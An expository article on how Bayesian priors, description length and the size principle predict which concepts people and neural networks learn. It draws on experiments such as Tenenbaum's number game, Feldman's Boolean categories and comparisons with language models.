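# Bayesian complexity measures and the concepts neural networks learn

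## Why examples alone do not fix a concept

Concept learning means using a limited set of examples to arrive at a rule that covers new cases. A child hears the word "dog" for five animals and then applies it to a sixth. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI systems, is trained on ten thousand labelled photographs and then labels a new one. In both cases, many rules fit the examples equally well, yet the learner ends up with one of them. Researchers use Bayesian complexity measures to try to predict which one. Each measure assigns every candidate rule a complexity score, converts that score into the rule's probability before any examples are seen, and weighs this probability against how well the rule fits the examples. Psychologists have used this approach to model people, and machine-learning researchers now use it to explain what large networks learn.

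A concept here is a function that takes an item and returns a label. If the only labels are "in" and "out", the function amounts to the set of items labelled "in". "Divisible by two" and "ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8" are the same concept despite their different wording, because they give the same answer for every whole number. Rules that disagree about even one item are different concepts. The hypothesis space is the set of concepts that a learner can represent and chooses among.

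The space of possible concepts is very large even when the items are simple. Suppose an item has seven features, each present or absent, so that there are 2^7 = 128 possible items. A concept over these items is a table with 128 rows and a yes or a no in each. There are 2^128 ways to fill in the table, about 3 × 10^38. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied how networks learn these concepts, which are Boolean functions (functions from yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output). Each label halves the number of functions that fit. After 64 labels, half the table, 2^64 functions remain, roughly 2 × 10^19. After 127 labels, two remain, and they disagree about the one item the learner has not seen.

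A learner with no preference among the remaining functions learns nothing from the examples about unseen inputs. For any unseen input, half of the 2^64 functions that fit the examples answer yes and half answer no, so a random pick among them is right half the time. Mingard and colleagues included such an unbiased learner for comparison, and it did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The problem grows with richer data. With ten possible labels and a hundred unseen pictures, there are 10^100 ways to label the new pictures, all compatible with a perfect score on the old ones.

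Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another when both fit the data. It works like an assumption about the world, which can be wrong, but no learner beats chance without some bias. Averaged over all possible target functions, every learner does equally badly on unseen inputs (the no-free-lunch theorem). Sterkenburg (2026) draws the same lesson for Bayesian learners in *Solomonoff Induction*, arguing that no starting point is universal because each contains assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others.

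### Weighing hypotheses with Bayes' rule

A learner could express its bias by leaving most functions out of consideration altogether. Bayesian accounts usually keep them in and give them unequal weight. With h for a hypothesis and D for the data, Bayes' rule reads:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(h | D) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. P(D) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. It is the same for every h, so it cancels when we compare two hypotheses.

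If the labels contain no errors, the likelihood is 1 for a function that matches every label and 0 for any other. Among the functions that fit, all differences in posterior probability therefore come from the prior, as *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the Boolean study, explains. Examples rule out some functions but do not change the ratio between the probabilities of any two that remain. An equal prior for all functions therefore gives the coin-tossing learner again. When labels are noisy, a mismatch lowers a function's likelihood without necessarily ruling it out, and with enough data the likelihood comes to dominate the prior, as *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) points out. With a handful of examples it usually does not, so most of the explanation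 for which concept is learned has to come from the prior.

### Complexity in bits

Bayes' rule does not specify the prior. One very general proposal is to give more prior probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to write it in a given language.

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* uses three sequences of 10,000 bits to show that any regularity permits compression, and that the amount of compression measures the regularity. The first sequence repeats the block 0001 2,500 times, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability the shortest program that prints it must contain roughly the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern, and a code that uses fewer bits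 for the common symbol can compress it to about 7,200 bits.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, takes this to its limit by measuring the length of the shortest program that outputs the object. For functions, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) uses K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f. In the seven-feature world, "the third feature is present" has a very short program, whereas a table filled in by coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than 128 bits. Nearly all concepts resemble the coin-toss table. There are 2^128 concepts but fewer than 2^100 programs shorter than 100 bits, so at most one concept in 2^28 (about 270 million) can have a program that short.

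No program can compute K in general. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require running all the shorter ones, and some of those never stop, with no general way to tell which. One can still approximate K from above, because the length of any program that outputs the object is an upper bound, and finding a shorter program lowers that bound. Shaw and colleagues use a version that admits only programs within fixed limits on time and memory, and its value falls towards K as the limits rise. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, but for short rules that constant can matter more than anything else.

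If a fair coin toss determines each bit of a program, the chance of producing a particular K-bit program is 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the prior. (The formal definition requires that no complete program be the beginning of another, which keeps the probabilities from summing to more than 1.) If two rules of 5 and 12 bits fit the examples equally well, their priors are 1/32 and 1/4,096, so the prior odds are 128 to 1 in favour of the shorter rule. The likelihoods cancel, so the posterior odds are also 128 to 1. This preference is a simplicity bias, with K as the measure of simplicity.

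Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction using this kind of prior in 1964, and its advocates present it as a solution to the problem of induction. Sterkenburg is sceptical. The method's predictions converge on the truth, wherever the truth is computable, because every computable hypothesis has some positive initial weight. Very different positive weights would also guarantee this, so it is unclear what the preference for short programs adds. The weights do affect how much loss the predictor accumulates along the way. If a predictor averages over hypotheses with weights w, its total log loss exceeds that of hypothesis h by at most −log2 w(h) bits, however long the sequence runs. For a 12-bit rule under the 2^(−K) prior, that limit is 12 bits, which is negligible over a million observations but large over ten.

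Predicting which concept a learner will acquire does not require settling whether the prior is justified. For this purpose, the prior is a claim about the learner, and experiments can provide evidence against it.

### Rules as messages: the two-part code

Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum of code lengths:

−log2 P(h | D) = −log2 P(h) − log2 P(D | h) + log2 P(D)

The last term is the same for every hypothesis, so the hypothesis with the highest posterior minimizes the sum of the first two terms on the right. Under the 2^(−K) prior, −log2 P(h) is K(h), the number of bits needed to describe the rule. The term −log2 P(D | h) is the number of bits needed to encode the data once the rule is known.

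Shaw and colleagues picture a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who both have the list of inputs. Alice wants to send the labels in as few bits as possible, and they have agreed that she will first send a rule, then whatever the rule leaves undetermined. In the seven-feature world, sending 64 raw labels takes 64 bits. The 5-bit rule fits perfectly, so with it Alice sends only 5 bits. With the 12-bit rule she sends 12. The 7-bit difference gives the same odds as before, 2^7 = 128. A rule longer than 64 bits would take more bits than the raw labels, however well it fitted.

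When labels are noisy, a short rule that misses some of them can be more probable than a longer rule that fits them better. Suppose each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Each label a rule misses then lowers its probability as much as adding log2 9, or about 3.2 bits, to its length. If the 12-bit rule correctly predicts two of the labels that the 5-bit rule misses, it gains 6.3 bits in fit but is 7 bits longer, so the short rule stays slightly more probable (128 to 81). If it correctly predicts three, it gains 9.5 bits, and the long rule is more probable by nearly six to one.

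The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in this two-part form in 1978 (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*). The textbook example, which Grünwald also uses, is curve fitting. For any n points with different x-values, a polynomial of degree at most n−1 passes through all of them. Once Bob has this curve, he needs very few extra bits to recover the data, but the curve has n coefficients to transmit, and it typically fits new points from the same source badly. A straight line takes few bits to send but leaves large errors to correct. The total is smallest for a curve between these two extremes.

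MDL and Bayesian reasoning match less closely than the algebra suggests. Grünwald and Roos explain that modern MDL includes codes with no separate part for the rule, such as one that predicts each item from the items before it. Vitányi and Li study an ideal version that minimises K(h) + K(D | h), where K is the length of the shortest program, and show that it agrees with Bayes' rule only under certain conditions. One condition is that the data have no pattern left over once the hypothesis is known. A thousand zeros fail this condition under the hypothesis of a fair coin, because that hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to encode them but a very short program can print them.

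The most probable hypothesis also does not always give the best prediction. In an example from Vitányi and Li, a coin lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, and the evidence favours 1/3 by two to one. Someone who adopts the more probable hypothesis expects heads with probability 1/3, while someone who averages over both expects it with probability 4/9. Knowing that a learner is Bayesian is therefore not enough to predict its behaviour, because a learner that settles on a single concept can behave differently from one that averages over many, even with identical priors and data.

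### Why the number of weights does not settle the matter

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The weights start random. During training, a loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in small steps, each of which reduces the loss on one batch of examples. The weights at the end of training determine a function, which is the concept the network has learned.

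Counting weights is a poor way to measure the complexity of what a neural network has learned, although counting coefficients works fairly well for polynomials. By weight count, large networks look certain to overfit, because they often have far more weights than training examples. The network that Mingard and colleagues trained on Boolean functions has ten layers, each 40 units wide, and well over ten thousand weights. At 32 bits each, the weights take up more than 300,000 bits, yet any concept over seven Boolean features fits into a table of 128 bits. Nearly all the information in the weights is irrelevant to the concept, because vast numbers of weight settings compute the same function. Shaw and colleagues note that researchers have also compressed many much larger networks to far below their nominal size.

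Statistical learning theory replaces the parameter count with capacity, roughly the richness of the set of functions that a model can express. Capacity is an improvement, but it does not single out a function either, since the Boolean network can express all 2^128 functions. Mingard and colleagues trained two versions of this network that were the same size but differed in the spread of their random starting weights. They ran each version from 1,000 random starts until it made no errors on 64 labels, and the runs ended at many different functions. With a narrow spread, the most common function was typically simpler than the target. With a wide spread, the networks typically learned functions more complex than the target, and their errors on simple targets were much larger. Size and capacity cannot explain this difference because they were the same in both versions. The spread changed the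 prior over functions, which is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute a given function.

Training may also fail to find a short description even when one exists. Shaw and colleagues hand-built a transformer, the type of network that underlies today's language models, to solve an algorithmic task with highly compressible weights. Their description-length objective favoured this solution, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to reach it.

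### Error size and concept identity

Much of the theory of generalisation is about how large a model's error on new data will be. Which concept the model has learned is a different question, but researchers often treat an answer to one as an answer to both. Mingard and colleagues ask separately why high-capacity models generalise at all and how to improve a model that already generalises fairly well, but both questions concern the size of the error.

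An error rate does not determine which concept a network has learned. Suppose a network has fitted 64 of the 128 labels and gets 6 of the other 64 wrong, an error of about 9%. There are 74,974,368 functions with exactly that record, one for each choice of the six wrong rows. If the test items come from the same source as the training items, even a perfect score can be consistent with two concepts that agree on everything the source ever produces but differ elsewhere.

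Suppose a model has to accept or reject strings of opening and closing brackets. The equal-count rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets. The nested rule also requires every closing bracket to pair with an earlier opening bracket, so `)(` passes the equal-count rule but fails the nested rule. Examples that include no string of this kind cannot distinguish the two rules. In the experiments of *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), each model trained on 200,000 distinct sequences five times. The test that separates the rules used only strings with equal counts and faulty nesting. A model that has learned the nested rule rejects them all and scores 100%, while one that has learned the equal-count rule accepts them all and scores 0%. The test counts the nested rule as correct by convention, so a model can score 0% without having made any mistake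 on training data that fit both rules.

The difference between which concept a network will learn and which concept is correct matters in practice when the network learns a shortcut, a feature that is easy to learn and predicts the training labels but stops working when conditions change. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when a simple system appears to solve a problem that engineers have struggled with for decades, it is most likely relying on a shortcut, even if it does well on held-out test data. For such problems, the paper recommends a prior that disfavors simple solutions, and it uses a deliberately small network to detect shortcuts in a dataset. This argument challenges simplicity as a guide to the right answer, but it may even support simplicity as a description of what learners do. If the argument is correct, a prior of 2^(−K) could correctly predict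 that a network will learn a concept that makes large errors once conditions change.

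## How the size of a concept guides learning from a few examples

When every example has an error-free label, all the rules that fit the examples have a likelihood of 1, so only the prior distinguishes between them. Children seldom learn words that way. A parent points at several dogs and calls each one "dog", but doesn't point at chairs and say "not a dog". The examples are all positive, and the speaker chose them because they belong to the category. A learner who assumes this can also use the likelihood to choose between the rules that fit, because it is higher for rules that cover fewer things.

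In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum studied learning from a few examples with the number game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule. The player sees one or more numbers drawn at random from those the program accepts, then judges how likely the program is to accept other numbers. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, people settle on powers of two, although "even numbers" and "numbers under 80" also fit all four examples.

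### Hypotheses, prior and likelihood

Tenenbaum's model has a hypothesis space of 5,083 concepts. Of these, 5,050 are intervals of consecutive numbers, from single numbers to all the numbers from 1 to 100. The other 33 are mathematical: odd, even, square, cube and prime numbers, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers ending in the same digit. He chose these two kinds because earlier analyses of people's judgments of how similar the digits 0 to 9 are had found both.

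The prior divides half of the total probability equally among the mathematical concepts, giving each about 1.5%. It divides the other half among the intervals, giving an interval h with |h| members a share proportional to |h| × e^(−|h|/10), which is greatest for intervals of ten numbers.

For the likelihood, the model assumes that each example is an independent draw from the concept and that every member has the same chance of coming up. For n examples X, this gives:

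P(X | h) = (1/|h|)^n if h contains all the examples, and 0 otherwise

According to the size principle, among concepts that contain all the examples, smaller ones gain probability relative to larger ones with each example. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and fifty even numbers up to 100, so each example favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/6, or about 8.3 to 1. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. If the concept were "even numbers", four random draws would all be one of these six powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries. If 1 also counts as a power of two, the smaller concept has seven members and the ratio is about 2,600 to 1.

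The two concepts have equal priors in this model, so the posterior ratio is also 4,800 to 1. A player who initially thought "even numbers" a hundred times more probable would still favour "powers of two" by 48 to 1.

### Small concepts and short descriptions

"Powers of two except 32" also contains all four examples, and it has only five members. Its likelihood is higher than that of "powers of two" by a factor of (6/5)^4, or about 2. Leaving out 4 as well gives a concept whose only members are the examples, 2, 8, 16 and 64. Its likelihood is about 5 times that of "powers of two", and no other concept that fits the examples can have a higher one. A learner guided by likelihood alone would therefore always memorise the examples, as long as its hypothesis space included every set of numbers.

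Only the prior can reject concepts such as "powers of two except 32". Tenenbaum's model gives this one a prior of zero by leaving it out of its list of 5,083 hypotheses. He says people prefer the most specific rules that also meet "some criterion of psychological simplicity", and the list stands in for that criterion. A prior that favours short rules would instead penalise the concept because "except 32" makes its rule longer.

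A concept's size and description length are different quantities, and either can rise while the other falls. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, "even numbers" has fifty members and a very short description. A list of fifty numbers picked by coin tosses is just as large, but takes close to 100 bits to write down. Adding "except 32" to a rule makes the concept smaller and the description longer.

The two-part code measures both quantities in bits. Once the receiver knows the rule, each example takes log2 |h| bits to send, so the total for n examples is the length of the rule plus n × log2 |h|. Dropping 32 from the powers of two saves about 0.26 bits per example, or just over 1 bit for four examples. Specifying which of the six members to drop takes about 2.6 bits, even if the word "except" takes none. The exception therefore makes the total longer after four examples, but would make it shorter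 after ten draws in which 32 never came up. This seems right, since a long run without 32 is some evidence that the program does not accept it.

### From graded judgments to sharp rules

To judge a new number y, the model adds up the posterior probabilities of all the concepts that contain it:

P(y is in the concept | X) = sum of P(h | X) over every h that contains y

In hypothesis averaging, the learner can make predictions without committing to a single concept, and those predictions are only as sharp as its posterior.

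Suppose there are only three hypotheses, with equal priors: "even numbers" (fifty members), "numbers from 11 to 20" (ten) and "powers of two" (six). After the single example 16, their posterior probabilities are 7%, 35% and 58%. The number 32 is both even and a power of two, so the probability that it belongs to the concept is 65%. The probability is 42% for 12, 35% for 17 and 7% for 50. These probabilities resemble judgments of similarity to 16, based partly on closeness and partly on shared mathematical properties, although the model doesn't compare numbers with each other. After the further examples 8, 2 and 64, the interval is ruled out and "powers of two" has nearly all the probability. The number 32 is now certain to belong to the concept, while the probability for 50 is about 1 in 4,800.

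More examples do not always produce a rule this quickly. No interesting mathematical concept fits 16, 23, 19 and 20, and the best candidates are overlapping intervals of similar size. The interval from 16 to 23 has eight members and the one from 15 to 24 has ten, so four examples favor the smaller interval by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4 to 1. Many intervals keep some probability, so the predictions fall off gradually on both sides of the examples. Judgments become sharper when the smallest concept that fits is much smaller than its nearest competitors.

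The model grew out of Roger Shepard's 1987 law of generalisation. The problem, as Navarro, Dry and Lee describe it in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, is that a learner knows one item has some property and must judge whether another item has it too. The probability of generalising falls roughly exponentially with the distance between the items in a psychological space, where items that seem alike lie close together. Shepard explained this by supposing that the property holds throughout some connected region of unknown position and size. The further away the second item is, the fewer of the regions containing the first item also contain the second.

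Shepard's explanation also averaged over hypotheses, but it covered only one example and one kind of hypothesis. Tenenbaum's version allows several examples, and the size principle narrows the generalisation gradient as they accumulate. It also allows concepts whose members are scattered, like the powers of two, so a learner who has seen 16 can rate 32 as more likely than 17 to belong to the concept. Whether this is a theory of similarity is disputed. Poth (2022), in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation*, argues that the Bayesian account unifies patterns of generalisation but not the notion of psychological similarity, and that it should complement similarity-based explanations rather than replace them.

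### Tests with people

In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, Tenenbaum tested the size principle by showing six people dots on a screen. He told them that each dot was a healthy combination of insulin and cholesterol levels, chosen at random from a rectangle of healthy levels, and asked them to guess the rectangle. Each person completed 216 trials, one for each combination of six horizontal ranges, six vertical ranges and six numbers of dots, from 2 to 50.

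If the learner draws the boundary where the probability of membership falls to one half, the model predicts how far the guess should extend beyond the dots. With a prior that assumes nothing about the scale of the rectangle, this distance is:

d = r × (2^(1/(n−1)) − 1)

Here r is the range that the n dots span in that direction. For dots spanning 4 units, the guess should extend 4 units beyond them with two dots, 1.7 with three and 0.3 with ten. A learner who always picks the smallest rectangle that fits would have d = 0 on every trial. One who averages over rectangles without the size principle would extend the guess by the same amount whatever the number or spread of the dots.

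People's guesses extended further when the dots were more spread out and less far when there were more dots, as the size principle predicts. The model produces this pattern under both priors that Tenenbaum tried, without any fitting. The close numerical match is weaker evidence because it required a prior with one adjustable number, the expected rectangle size, which was set to 5 units in a window 24 units wide. The scale-free prior did not reproduce how the guesses levelled off at wide ranges when there were few dots.

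In the number game, eight people rated 30 test numbers on each trial. After one example, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, slightly higher for numbers that seemed more like the example. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two close to 1 and other numbers close to 0, and after 60, 80, 10 and 30, they did the same for multiples of ten. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, their ratings fell below one half once a number was about 2 or 3 outside the range of the examples.

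The full model explained 91% of the variance in these ratings. Without the size principle, it explained 74%, because it handled single examples well but did not sharpen its predictions as more examples were added. Replacing the full model's average over concepts with the single concept of highest likelihood lowered the figure to 47%. That version did well when one rule stood out but otherwise generalized far too narrowly, because the smallest concept containing 16, for example, is the interval containing only 16.

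Tenenbaum found the same ordering when people learned a made-up word, "blicket", from photographs. They saw either one example or three, such as three dalmatians, three dogs of different breeds or three different animals. The full model reached 0.98, compared with 0.83 without the size principle and 0.76 without averaging. After seeing three dalmatians, people mostly stopped extending the word to other dogs.

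All these fits relied partly on the modeler's choices. In the number game, Tenenbaum chose the hypotheses and could adjust both the share of the prior given to mathematical concepts and the typical interval size. For the word task, he built the hypothesis space from the participants' similarity judgments. The high figures therefore show that a Bayesian model can describe the data when given a suitable hypothesis space. The comparisons between versions of the model are more informative, because the change from gradients to rules was hard to reproduce without both averaging and the size principle.

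### When the examples do not come from the concept

The size principle depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose a player picks 16, 8, 2 and 64 herself, asks the program about each, and gets a yes each time. A program that accepts even numbers would accept all four, and so would one that accepts powers of two. The likelihood of these answers is 1 under both rules, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 instead of 4,800 to 1. The player's choice of numbers reflects her own interests, so it isn't evidence about the rule.

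Strong sampling is the assumption that the examples were drawn from the concept. Weak sampling is the assumption that the items were selected independently of the concept and then labelled as members or non-members. Classifiers are usually trained in a way that resembles weak sampling, since the inputs come from some general source and are labelled afterwards. The size principle therefore cannot explain which Boolean function a network learns from labelled inputs, because accepting fewer inputs does not raise the likelihood of a function that matches the labels.

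Few real situations are purely one or the other. Navarro and colleagues give the example of someone learning how strong beer is. The first four beers all have about 4.5% alcohol, but two are the same brand and all are Australian, so they amount to fewer than four independent draws. A sensible learner would not be very surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5%. Their model lets θ be the probability that an example really is a draw from the concept. With N possible items, the likelihood of one example that fits is:

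P(x | h) = (1 − θ)/N + θ/|h|

The parameter θ ranges from 0 (weak sampling) to 1 (strong sampling). In the number game, even a fairly small θ gives a clear preference for the smaller concept. The four examples favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 1,200 to 1 when θ is one half, and by about 30 to 1 when θ is one tenth.

In two experiments with items that varied along a single dimension, Navarro and colleagues found that most people's judgments fitted a mixture of the two assumptions. The weight given to each varied widely between people and also depended on the structure of the examples. Earlier studies had averaged over participants, which can hide such differences. Some had also told people that the examples were random draws from the concept, as Tenenbaum did in the rectangle task. People can evidently use the size principle when told this, but that doesn't show that everyone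 uses it by default.

Raising θ narrows the gradient around the examples, but so does a prior that gives small concepts more weight. Experimenters cannot distinguish these two explanations using a single set of judgments, so they have to track how the same person's judgments change across several sets of examples.

### Language models in the number game

A public dataset for this game contains the yes-or-no judgments of 606 people on 255 sets of one to four examples, with every number from 1 to 100 as a test item. For *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (December 2025), Bazigaran and Sohn gave each set to OpenAI's o1-mini ten times. They compared the people's answers and o1-mini's answers with versions of the Bayesian model, using a divergence that runs from 0 (identical responses) to 1.

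| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, equal weight on rules and intervals | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Weight on rules and noise level fitted to the data | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Most probable concept only, no averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Concept with the highest likelihood only, no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

People's answers were closer to the baseline model's than o1-mini's were, mainly because of the sets with a single example. When shown one number, people accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared a mathematical property with it, while o1-mini mostly accepted only the number itself. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the baseline as people were. The prior fitted to people's answers put 90% of its weight on rules. The prior fitted to o1-mini's answers put all of its weight on rules,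 and those answers showed little sign of concepts based on how close numbers are to each other.

The version with no prior, which learns by likelihood alone, fits o1-mini best. Given one number, this learner favours the smallest concept in the hypothesis space that fits, which is that number alone, so it memorises the number. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that o1-mini relies on maximum likelihood. This explanation is post hoc, and the fit, at 0.42, is still worse than the baseline model's fit to people.

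Removing the size principle slightly improved the fit to the human data, lowering the divergence from 0.36 to 0.33, whereas removing the averaging raised it to 0.60. The size principle had a much larger role in the results from Tenenbaum's eight participants. His sets of four examples either matched a compact rule or lay close together, the cases where size matters most. The public dataset includes sets of fewer than four examples and many kinds of concept, some as unusual as 2^n + 1, so the principle may have had less effect. Even so, this larger dataset supports averaging far more clearly than it supports the size principle.

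Other language models have made the opposite error of accepting too many numbers. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested five models on the 146 sets from the same data that fitted at least two of their 33 hypotheses. They measured how often a model's answers matched the smallest concept that fitted, and whether this became more common as examples were added. For 93, 43, 83 and 53, the smallest concept is "ends in 3", which the size principle favours over "odd numbers" by 625 to 1. People's majority answers moved strongly towards the smallest concept as the sets grew. When the language models were asked a plain question, their answers mostly did not. Llama-3-8B accepted 85% of all test numbers, while people accepted 24%.

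OpenAI's GPT-4o behaved much like people once the prompt listed the mathematical properties of each example and of the test number. It already knew these properties, since it answered questions about them almost perfectly, but it had made little use of them when the prompt did not list them. Padmanabhan and colleagues take this as evidence that language models need explicit access to the hypothesis space. But the result does not establish that GPT-4o weighs concepts by size. A model that used no probabilities and accepted only numbers with every property the examples share would also move towards the smallest concept as the examples ruled out accidental properties.

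Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 258 psychology experiments on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. On the text experiments, the best model reached an average R² of 0.59 with people's mean responses, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. On the video experiments, the figures were 0.43 and 0.92. Larger models matched people better, but the match improved much more slowly than scores on mathematics and coding tests. These results are averages over many topics, from moral judgment to physical reasoning, so they do not show whether newer models play the number game more like people than older ones do.

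## Short rules as a prior: evidence from people

Tenenbaum's model used a hand-picked list of hypotheses in place of a preference for simple rules. If people favour short rules, they should find concepts with long rules harder to learn, even when the concepts have the same number of members.

### Six types of category

The best-known data on this question are older than the theory and come from Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, who compared categories of equal size in 1961. Each object has three features with two possible values each, so there are eight objects, and each category contains four of them. There are 70 such categories, but most are copies of one another with the features or values swapped, which leaves six types. The table gives an example of each type, using objects that are black or white, triangular or square, and small or large.

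| Type | Members of the category | Formula length according to Feldman |
|---|---|---|
| I | Black objects | 1 |
| II | Black triangles and white squares | 4 |
| III | Small black objects and large triangles | 6 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the properties black, triangular and small | 6 |
| V | Black objects except the large black square, plus the large white square | 6 |
| VI | Objects with exactly one or all three of the properties black, triangular and small | 10 |

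People found type I easiest and type II next. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and type VI was the hardest. In type VI, changing any one feature moves an object into or out of the category, so knowing only one or two features doesn't help predict membership.

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), the psychologist Jacob Feldman explained this order by the length of the shortest formula for each type, using only "and", "or" and "not". His measure, Boolean complexity, is the number of literals in that formula, where each mention of a feature or its negation counts as one literal. It is a description length measured in literals instead of bits.

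Type III shows how the shortening works. Write B for black, T for triangular, S for small and ¬ for "not". Listing the four members takes 12 literals:

BTS or BT¬S or B¬TS or ¬BT¬S

BTS and B¬TS differ only in shape, so BS covers both. BT¬S and ¬BT¬S differ only in colour, so T¬S covers both. The whole category is therefore:

BS or T¬S

This formula has four literals, but Feldman's formula for type III has six. He grouped the three black members together, which leads to "B(T or S) or ¬BT¬S". Finding the shortest formula is intractable in general, so he used approximate methods, which here stopped before reaching it. The five-literal formula "B(T or S) or TS" is also shorter than the one he gives for type IV.

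With these two corrections, the lengths for the six types are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Types II and III now tie, although people find type II easier. The lengths also now differ for types III, IV and V, which people find about equally hard. Type I still has the shortest formula and type VI the longest. Feldman presented formula length as a simple explanation of the observed order, but the exact match with that order depended on how he shortened the formulas.

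### Forty-one concepts

The order of the six types was well known by 2000, so even a perfect match would only have explained a known result. Feldman's main test included those six among all 41 types with three or four features and two to four objects in the smaller group. His 215 participants saw drawings of "amoebas" on a single screen, divided into members and non-members of a species, for 10 to 20 seconds. They then classified all of them from memory.

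Accuracy fell as complexity rose. It was also higher when the species was the smaller group on the screen than when it was the larger one. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variance (R² = 0.50). Complexity cannot explain the advantage of the smaller group, because a concept and its opposite have formulas of the same length. This advantage does account for an old finding that people learn "black and square" more easily than "black or square". Both rules have two literals, but the "and" concept covers a quarter of the objects and the "or" concept covers three quarters.

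Feldman also looked separately at each group of types with the same number of features and examples. With results averaged over the two versions of each concept, complexity alone explained between 37% and 98% of the variance within a group. Two of the six groups contain only three types, so a high percentage in those groups is weak evidence.

Chater (2000), in the commentary *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond Boolean concepts. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, reported that a description-length model also accounted well for how people learn categories that vary along two dimensions. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, found a similar trend in language models, which learned numerical concepts from examples in a prompt and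 were less accurate on those with longer formulas.

Feldman's participants saw the correct label of every amoeba, so only one concept fitted what they had seen. His experiments therefore measured how hard a concept is to absorb and remember, not which concept people choose when several fit.

### A prior from a grammar

*A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) turns formula length into a prior over rules. In its Rational Rules model, a rule is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is a list of conditions joined by "and". A grammar builds the rule through a series of choices: whether to add another alternative, whether to add another condition, and which feature and value each condition mentions. The rule's prior is the product of the probabilities of these choices, so longer rules generally have lower priors. Goodman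 and colleagues averaged over all possible values of these probabilities instead of setting them by hand.

The likelihood allows for exceptions. Each example that a rule gets wrong multiplies the rule's likelihood by e^(−b), the probability that any given example is an outlier the learner should ignore. The higher b is, the less the learner tolerates exceptions.

A category that Medin and Schaffer devised in 1978 illustrates the calculation. Objects have four features, each with a value of 0 or 1. Learners see five members (0001, 0101, 0100, 0010 and 1000) and four non-members (0011, 1001, 1110 and 1111). The short rule "feature 1 is 0" correctly classifies seven of the nine, all but 1000 and 0011. The longer rule "features 1 and 3 are both 0, or features 2 and 4 are both 0" correctly classifies all nine.

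For the short rule, the grammar adds one alternative and stops. If the chance of adding an alternative is p, this happens with probability p(1 − p), which averages 1/6 over all values of p from 0 to 1. The other table entries come from averages of the same kind.

| Choices | Short rule | Long rule |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alternatives | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Number of conditions | 1/6 | 1/105 |
| Features | 1/4 | 1/840 |
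| Values | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Prior (product) | 1/288 | about 1/17,000,000 |

The prior odds are about 59,000 to 1 in favour of the short rule. (The paper's formula gives the short rule a prior of 1/288, but the paper prints half that value.) The short rule makes two errors, so the posterior odds are 59,000 × e^(−2b). With b = 1, each example has a 37% chance of being an outlier, and the odds favour the short rule by about 8,000 to 1. With b = 6, the chance is 0.25%, and the odds favour the long rule by nearly 3 to 1. Even then, the long rule has only about 6% of the posterior probability, because many other rules share the rest.

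Showing the same examples N times has the same effect as multiplying b by N, since a repeated example is less likely to be a mistake. The model therefore predicts that people will start with short, imperfect rules and move to longer, exact ones. McKinley and Nosofsky found this pattern in 1993. In their task, two features each predicted the category fairly reliably, and a combination of two others predicted it perfectly. People relied on the individual features after one round of training and on the combination by the end. Rational Rules explained 69% of the variance in the early judgments with b = 1, and 95% in the late ones with b = 7.

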